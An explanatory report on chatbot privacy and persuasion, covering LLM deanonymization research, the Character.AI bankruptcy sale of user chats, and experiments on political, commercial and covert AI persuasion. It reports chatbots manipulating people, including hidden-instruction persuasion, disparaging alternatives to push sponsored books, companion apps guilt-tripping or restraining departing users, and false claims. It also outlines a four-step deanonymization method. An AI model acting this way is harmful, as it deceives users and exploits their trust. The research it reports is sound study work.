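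Policies set out what a company allows itself to do, which may differ from what it does. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contract workers who read chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one user from the chats they saw.

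King and colleagues argue that a conversation reveals more than a search or a form because it supplies context. Someone asking a chatbot for medical help may disclose that he has HIV and also that he caught it by injecting drugs. The argument is plausible, but it rests on examples. Ten years of searches, locations and purchases might reveal more about a person than a month of chats. Some companies hold both kinds of record, so a user's chats add to the data they already have. Microsoft uses Bing searches and clicks on adverts to train its AI, and Meta uses posts and photos from its social networks.

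### What a model can work out

People can reveal personal facts without stating them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for each writer's age, sex, location, income and other attributes. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre, points to Melbourne. The researchers checked the models' guesses against the answers of people who had read the same comments, so the study measured how well a model can replace a human reader, which it did at about a hundredth of the cost.

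Re-identification attaches a name to an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

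Recall is the share of findable people whom the method correctly identifies, here 226 of 338, or 67 per cent. Precision is the share of the method's answers that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90 per cent. An attacker can usually raise precision by answering only when the match looks very strong, but will then find fewer people.

For larger numbers of people, the researchers built a method with four steps:

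1. A model extracts revealing details from each person's writing, such as jobs, towns and hobbies.
2. The system turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar people have similar lists, and finds the closest candidates.
3. A model compares the candidates and picks the likeliest one, or declines to choose.
4. The system scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards those below a chosen score.

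Lermen and colleagues used this method to try to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99 per cent precision, it found the right account for 45.1 per cent of the profiles. An older technique, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, did so for 0.1 per cent. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into two sets at least a year apart, as if each person had abandoned one account and opened another. The method matched the two sets for about a third of the users at the same precision.

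When the researchers gave the method only people's opinions of films, recall at 99 per cent precision fell to 2.8 per cent. Recall also depended heavily on how much people had written. At 90 per cent precision, the method matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who talks to a companion app every evening produces far more material than these film comments.

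These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues say these people's profiles are easier to identify than most. Every person in these tests also had a match in the pool. Suppose an attacker looks for 1,000 people on a forum that only 100 of them use. If the method finds 45 of the 100 but also wrongly matches 1 per cent of the other 900 to a stranger's account, it makes nine false identifications, and its precision is only 83 per cent.

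The test data most similar to chatbot logs came from interviews that an AI system conducted with 125 scientists about their work. Anthropic had published the transcripts with some details removed. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 transcripts in which the scientists discussed past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not check with certainty. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish papers on the subjects they talk about.

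A chatbot company rarely needs to re-identify its users, since it usually has their email addresses. Re-identification matters when someone else receives chats without names. It also affects people who have never used a chatbot, because the method works just as well on their old forum posts.

### Prices set from personal data

A company could use what people confide to a chatbot to set the prices they pay, as well as to choose their adverts. If Joan mentions that she has to reach her sister by Friday, an airline that learned this could charge her more for the flight. It is not known whether any seller has used a chat to set a price.

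Personalised prices seem to have been uncommon in online shops a few years ago. For a 2018 study, the European Commission had testers visit 160 websites while posing as different kinds of customer. Prices differed in about 6 per cent of comparisons, usually by less than 2 per cent. About three in five of the sites changed the order of the products they showed, which can also lead people to spend more.

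In January 2025, FTC staff reported that firms selling pricing software could use a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements to set prices, and that the firms they examined had at least 250 clients. But the staff illustrated the practice with hypothetical shoppers and didn't measure how many real shoppers paid more.

Sellers can charge shoppers different prices without using their personal data. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, published a test in which volunteers looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. Some items cost up to 23 per cent more for some shoppers than for others. Instacart said it had varied prices at random without using personal data, and it soon ended the trials. To detect personal pricing through a chatbot, researchers would need to compare accounts that differ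 only in what the user has told the chatbot, for example that a trip is urgent.

### Leaks and public links

Breaches of companion apps are well documented, but only as separate incidents, so they don't show how likely a given user is to be exposed. In 2024 a hacker took data from Muah.ai, a site for sexual companions, including about 1.9 million email addresses and the prompts users had written to create their companions. In October 2025 the security outlet Cybernews reported that two other apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server unprotected, so anyone who found it could read more than 43 million messages from some 400,000 people.

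An unprotected server can expose bank records just as easily, so these leaks don't reflect a weakness peculiar to AI. But the harm is harder to undo than the theft of a card number, which a bank can replace, because a sexual fantasy exposed beside its author's email address can't be made private again.

Some users have shared a chat through a link without realising that this could make it public. ChatGPT had an option that let search engines list shared chats. King and colleagues note that OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash, and that Amazon also lets search engines list chats shared from its chatbot, though without the user's name. In August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, including some with medical questions and personal details.

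### Police, courts and safety staff

Police have obtained people's searches and emails for years, and they can now obtain chats in the same way. In October 2025 Forbes described what it called the first known US warrant for ChatGPT prompts. A man suspected of running child-abuse websites had told an undercover agent about some of his requests to ChatGPT. Investigators then asked OpenAI who had typed them, rather than starting with a known account and asking for its prompts.

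OpenAI reported about 70 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, while Google receives hundreds of thousands a year. By this measure, chats had added little to police surveillance by the end of 2024. Requests to OpenAI have probably grown since, along with its user base.

Civil lawsuits can affect many more people at once. *Position* describes a May 2025 order in which a federal court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others required OpenAI to preserve consumers' chats, including deleted ones. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September. In November the court ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. A protective order limits what the lawyers may do with the chats. But the users weren't parties to the case,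 and the results of Lermen and colleagues suggest that a determined reader could still identify some of them after their names were removed.

Companies also search chats for signs of danger. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to hurt others, human reviewers read the conversation and may report an imminent threat to the police. It said it was not reporting cases of self-harm out of respect for users' privacy. In February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, but decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

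Lowering the threshold might have helped in that case, but it would expose many harmless people. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 5,000 are planning violence. A scanner that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else would produce 4,500 correct alerts and about 500,000 false ones. Someone would then have to read half a million innocent people's conversations, or the company would have to report people based on the scanner alone. Companies could publish their real figures so that people could judge whether the protection is worth the intrusion.

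Scanning also creates new records. Character.AI assigned risk scores to users it had flagged and later included those scores in what it offered for sale.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice it published in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' worries about lawsuits, some of them over users' deaths. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that he told the court 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it.

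Character.AI wanted to sell its app and the conversations stored with it in a bankruptcy sale. Within two days, 40 state attorneys general had asked the court to protect users (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). Their filing described a test by consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me", an exchange quoted in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). The chatbot may have produced what a therapist would probably say, but a user in distress would have had little reason to check the privacy policy.

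Character.AI's privacy policy told users that the company did not sell personal information for money, yet allowed it to transfer their information if the business was sold. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on what the sale would mean for users. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) announced that Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist, had been chosen.

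Disney had already offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without any user data. For the rest, Character.AI picked Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old firm, as its opening bidder on 14 November. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the name of the firm's financial backer secret. It then disclosed that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

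Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract that Character.AI and the buyer signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent and freeing the buyer from liability for past conversations. Character.AI gave assurances about users' consent and its age checks, but those assurances would lapse when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments in the contract about privacy or safety after the closing.

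By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the sale of Character.AI's assets covered the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats included sexual exchanges, some with children, and conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The sale would also transfer users' IP addresses, which can indicate where a person lives.

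The attorneys general argued that state law forbids such a sale. They said that under the terms signed in November, the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Those terms gave users less protection than a privacy analyst had expected in October, when she told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old policy until users agreed to a new one. The states asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on them.

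Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. It had raised its offer from $10 million to $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million including other payments, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The next day the company answered its critics in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It said that it was not selling to a data buyer, and that the new owner would keep running the platform and receive users' information so that they could still access their characters and chat histories. It also said the transfer would exclude under-18s' accounts and any data associated with them.

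The reply is partly right. Deleting every chat would protect privacy, but it would also take companions away from people who are attached to them. The price does not suggest that the buyer valued the chats highly, either. The cash comes to about $1.18 per US account, and it also paid for the brand, the app and the AI models. But even if the buyer intends in December to run the app, it can still find other uses for the chats in March. The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to high privacy standards, but only a binding term or a court order would hold Smirks and Pangs to them.

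Excluding under-18 accounts may also leave gaps. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, so someone who confided in a chatbot at 17, before the ban, may now have an adult account. The states object to the sale of any chats that users created as minors, while the company has promised to hold back under-18s' accounts. The exclusion could also miss a child who gave a false age.

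Deleting a chat does not remove what a model learned from it. Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations, and Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built them. The states cited cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2022, the FTC ordered the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to destroy any models or algorithms built with personal information the company had collected from children under 13. A similar order here could destroy much of what the buyer is paying for, so creditors would resist it.

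The hearing on the sale is set for 7 and 8 December. As of 5 December, Judge Brendan Shannon had not ruled, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month. Failing companies can also sell other kinds of intimate data. The genetic testing firm 23andMe went through a similar dispute in 2025.

### What disclosure would settle

A fairly simple experiment could show whether chats reveal more about people than older kinds of records do. Volunteers would donate their search histories, social media posts and chatbot logs from the same year, and one model would try to infer the same facts from each. The volunteers would then check its guesses. If the chats revealed little that the searches had not, concern about data collection would apply to Google's search engine as much as to ChatGPT.

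Other answers are in the companies' own files. A company could report how many chats its reviewers read, how many alerts its scanners raise, how many people it reports to the police and how often the danger proves real. It could also list everyone who received chats during the year, including contractors, advertisers, litigants and governments. Sellers could disclose which personal details affect their prices, and outsiders could check these disclosures by comparing the prices offered to accounts that differ only in those details.

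Character.AI may already hold the most useful evidence in its own case. According to the states' filings, it told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of the sources of each model's training data and the consents that applied. If the ombudsman examined those records and published her findings, users could learn whether their conversations had been used to train a model that is about to be sold.

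## How far chatbots change what people believe and buy

Chatbots are very persuasive in experiments that pay people to discuss an assigned subject. In ordinary use, people pick their own subjects and can stop reading, so these experiments may overstate what a company could achieve. The best field trial so far suggests that they do for politics. Shopping may be different, because customers ask for the advice themselves.

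### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

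The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers. All but the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The AI still moved opinion further than every group, beating the ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the tournament's best by 5.6, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6.

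The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. These debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

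The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. The human and AI groups that made more claims changed more minds. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information faster. The slowdown is strong evidence that speed and length matter, but the evidence that the claims themselves persuade people is weaker because it is a correlation.

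The fourth experiment compared the AI's fundraising with that of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The canvassers had to persuade strangers by text, without using their voices or faces.

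Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising test, participants received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

### Facts, falsehoods and personal data

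An earlier and much larger study had already suggested that chatbots persuade best by supplying information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive.

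The chatbots' factual claims were often wrong. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, and 78 per cent otherwise. The researchers also built a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This made open-weight models more persuasive but slightly less accurate. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist may not need the most advanced AI.

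False claims seem to be a by-product of this kind of persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims, however, since in the 2026 experiments people's sense that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

Personal data made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to effects of about nine points, and no method added more than one point. In the covert experiment on Reddit, profiling the targets also produced almost no gain. These results weaken the claim that surveillance makes political persuasion much more powerful.

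These findings do not rule out that personal data could make a companion app more persuasive. The study used only a few demographic facts and a short statement of opinion, which reveal much less than months of confidences about debt or loneliness. Every chatbot in the study could also adapt to what the participant said during the conversation, so the comparison measured only the effect of the extra data.

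### Getting people to act

Giving an opinion in a survey takes little effort, and people often fail to act on what they say they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on another website. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

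The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the AI could combine all the strategies. The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and changed opinions mainly among those who did not.

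A chatbot could therefore get many people to act without changing their opinions, and a study that measured only opinions would miss this effect. But signing a petition is a small act, and the researchers had paid the participants to have the conversation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting familiar with it by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. Many transferred their preferences from the chatbot they already used.

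The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group, of 1,422 people, used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when there was a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view on basic income.

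Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income.

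The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 of a standard deviation (SD) towards the side the chatbot argued for. The single overt conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. If the proposal had been on a ballot, support would have shifted by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 after the overt conversation.

### What the 0.034 means

The estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069, so the result is compatible with no effect or with one about twice as large as the estimate, but not with anything close to 0.36. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they had registered a one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the direction the chatbot argued. In a two-sided test, it would fall right at the usual threshold for significance. The 1-point shift in votes is even less certain, with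 an interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

The average also includes the 40 per cent of people who never saw the chatbot mention basic income. If the hidden instruction affected only the other 60 per cent, the effect among them was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. This assumption is reasonable, since the instruction applied only when the subject could come up. But if the chatbot had also slanted its answers about taxes or welfare without naming basic income, 0.057 would be too high.

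The researchers made a stricter calculation that counted only people to whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side, since some mentions were neutral or hedged. Being in the covert group raised the chance of this by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD among those it reached. The interval runs from zero to 0.136, and its upper end is well under half the effect of the overt conversation.

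Rarity thus explains only part of the gap. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversations. The researchers also measured the overt effect immediately, while many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had included an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. That figure is only suggestive, because the researchers chose this group after the fact and it was not random.

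The overt effect would probably have faded too. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If opinions on basic income faded at the same rate, the overt effect would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.14. Velez and colleagues had planned to test this with a second survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

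A pilot on the same platform suggests that hiding a chatbot's aim does not by itself make its persuasion weak. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced account or had a hidden instruction to defend social media's effects on mental health. The hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.17 SD, with 0.10 SD remaining three weeks later. Participants knew the subject, and only the chatbot's aim was hidden. The company in the main trial lacked a long conversation on the right subject.

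### What the trial leaves open

The trial tested one policy. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on abortion or immigration, where people hold firmer views. Those topics came up in less than half a per cent of conversations, but a company might care more about something its users discuss every day. A chatbot designed to make people trust a certain kind of medicine, or borrow more, could have more chances to influence them.

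Participants had also known the chatbot for only a month, and they knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion. A companion that someone has confided in for years might have more influence. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among the rest, which faintly suggests this, but the difference could easily be chance. The effect showed no sign of growing from week to week, though eight weeks with a handful of mentions reveal little about what would happen over years.

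The chatbot mostly waited for users to raise a suitable subject, whereas a real platform can choose subjects for them. The share of people reached nearly doubled after the researchers added their news story and suggested topics, and a companion app that starts conversations itself could reach even more. Users notice when a platform steers conversations clumsily, as they did when Grok began talking about South Africa in unrelated chats.

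Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. However, they sent about as many messages as the others, so the trial does not show that a company would lose customers. A company may also have less reason to worry about losing users who are attached to a particular companion.

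### Steering shoppers

Someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy gives it an immediate chance to persuade them, which the political chatbot had to wait for. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading AI models.

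| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

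The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books each person named as promoted that were sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. When the chatbot argued for sponsored books without labelling them, only 22 per cent of participants reported any bias, but those who did usually named a sponsored book.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless it had been told to sell. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, the share of shoppers choosing them rose from 26.8 to 61.2 per cent, which means the arguments changed the choice of about one shopper in three. This supports the case for keeping advertising separate from the system that writes the answers, as OpenAI says it does. Labels are a weaker safeguard, since the share with labels was 55.5 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

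The chatbots sold sponsored books mainly by disparaging the alternatives. They described sponsored books at greater length and more warmly, and described the others flatly or with doubts and warnings. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot disparaged the alternatives more, and when it tied the sponsored book to their own tastes. The second finding suggests that personal information may help more in selling than in political argument, which would make sense because tastes in novels vary from person to person more than the facts about a tax do. But these are correlations, and the personal details came from the conversation itself.

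It is less clear whether people would buy what the chatbot recommended, because participants didn't spend their own money but could swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had argued for the sponsored books.

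Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced readers. It could also mean that well-reviewed novels are about equally good, so the steering did readers very little harm. Which explanation is right would matter more for a loan or a medicine, where the product that earns the company the most may be much worse for the customer. A real advertiser could choose whom to target, while the experiment assigned sponsorship at random.

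*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a survey of 48 people in which only two found ads in chatbots' answers acceptable. Some worried that they would trust the AI too much to notice a hidden ad, and most of the book buyers did fail to notice.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

An AI system can also influence people while it helps them express their own views. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested questions. Some had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased toward one side. For example, if someone writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", the tool might suggest an argument for abolishing it.

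Participants who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About 30 per cent of participants accepted none of the suggested words, but their views shifted too, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The suggestions also influenced people more than the same text did when they only read it.

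*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers one possible reason. It found that people writing with such tools stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and develop what the AI suggests. Even a writer who rejects a suggestion has spent a moment thinking about the tool's argument instead of her own.

About three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, says they warned people both before and after and "nothing helped". An earlier experiment with more than 1,500 people, described in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), found that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write in agreement with it. Most of them did not notice the bias either.

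A shift of half a point is about the same as the effect of the single overt conversation about basic income, and roughly ten times the covert effect, though the issues and participants differed, so the comparison is rough. These experiments also share the main weakness of the conversation studies, which is that the researchers chose the subject and measured opinions straight afterwards. Few people write about the death penalty in an ordinary week, but a writing tool doesn't have to bring up politics, because it is already available when someone starts a letter to a newspaper or a post about an election.

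### A field study that would settle it

The missing evidence would come from a trial of a year or more on platforms people already use, including at least one companion app. Users would agree in advance that the chatbot might try to influence them, without knowing how, and independent researchers would explain everything at the end. To avoid harm, the chatbot could try to steer users' choices between similar brands, equally good charities or little-known policies, in a direction chosen at random for each person.

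The trial would compare an unmodified chatbot with one that waits for openings and one whose platform also raises the subject. In each of the last two groups, only half the chatbots could draw on everything the user had told them, to show whether stored confidences make persuasion stronger. Researchers would record actual purchases and donations as well as opinions, and ask again several months after the persuasion stopped.

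Such a trial would have to be large. Halving the width of the confidence interval in the basic-income trial would take about four times as many people, or roughly 10,000 in the final survey, and comparing several versions of the chatbot would take more. Asking for consent would make participants a little more suspicious than ordinary users, so the trial might underestimate the effect. The anger over the Reddit experiment shows why researchers can't leave consent out.

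A shopping trial would be easier to run, because sellers already record what people buy. A retailer could randomly assign customers either a neutral assistant or one that promotes the most profitable products, then compare how much they paid and how much they returned. If customers with the second assistant paid more and returned goods more often, the steering would have cost them money, which the book experiment could not show.

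## Whether companion apps keep users by emotional pressure

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments tried to change people's opinions or sell them books. The company behind a companion app may simply want its users to stay. Researchers have shown that several popular apps put emotional pressure on people who say they are leaving, but know much less about whether the companies intended this.

### How the apps answer a goodbye

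Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School team's research on what happens next. In a preliminary study of three companion apps, the team found that nearly a quarter of users said they were leaving, and did so more often after longer conversations.

The team then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. For each test the researchers opened a new account or a fresh conversation, so the chatbot had no history with the user. After four exchanges they sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two people judged which were manipulative.

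In five of the six apps, some of the replies put emotional pressure on the user. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across the five. The average was 43 per cent in an earlier version of the study, and Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* uses that figure.

Flourish, an app designed for mental health and well-being, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate is below about 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Including it lowers the average rate across the apps to 31 per cent. The result shows that a chatbot can hold a friendly conversation without pressuring people to stay. It doesn't show why Flourish differs, because its model, instructions and customers may all differ from those of the other apps.

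The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment, described below, which tested five of the six.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
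| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraining the user | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% | Not tested |
| Polite goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | | 16 seconds |

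The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic.

About a quarter of the five apps' replies count as manipulative even if we leave out every reply that used the "You're leaving already?" tactic. A sceptic might exclude those because a friend could say the same thing at the door without manipulating anyone. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says the number of manipulative replies was much larger than anyone on the team had expected.

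### Whether the pressure works

To test whether such replies keep people talking, the team paid 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The software then prompted them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five lines from the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

All five lines kept people longer than the polite farewell did, from about 26 seconds longer for the weakest line to about 80 for the most effective. The increase in engagement of up to 14-fold that press reports often cite refers to the number of messages sent. People who received the polite farewell sent almost none, an average of 0.23, while those who received the hint that they would miss something sent an average of 3.6.

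People's ratings of how they had felt suggest that curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and that anger led them to write more messages but not to stay longer. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. The researchers randomised Jessie's lines but not people's feelings, so the evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about how long they stayed.

In much of the extra conversation, people were trying to leave. The researchers read 250 exchanges in which the participant wrote at least one more message after saying they were leaving. In three-quarters of them, the person said so again. About 43 per cent answered politely, and some reassured Jessie before they went. Another 15 per cent reacted with discomfort or annoyance, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?" That share rose to a third among those whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm.

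The experiment may exaggerate the hint's effect. Some difference would arise in any conversation, because "I want to say one more thing" invites a reply and "Goodbye and take care" does not. Participants were also leaving because the software had instructed them to, and they may have had nothing urgent to do next.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Its effect therefore doesn't depend on attachment, though a stranger's reaction to Jessie is weak evidence of how someone would react after talking to the same companion for a year.

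Clingy replies could drive customers away. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after "I need you" and 74 after the grabbed arm. The hint, which was the most effective tactic, was also one of the least risky for the company, with an average of 43, no different from the neutral farewell.

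In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. Readers still rated all five lines as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. De Freitas also reports that curiosity has less effect on people who see an intent to manipulate them.

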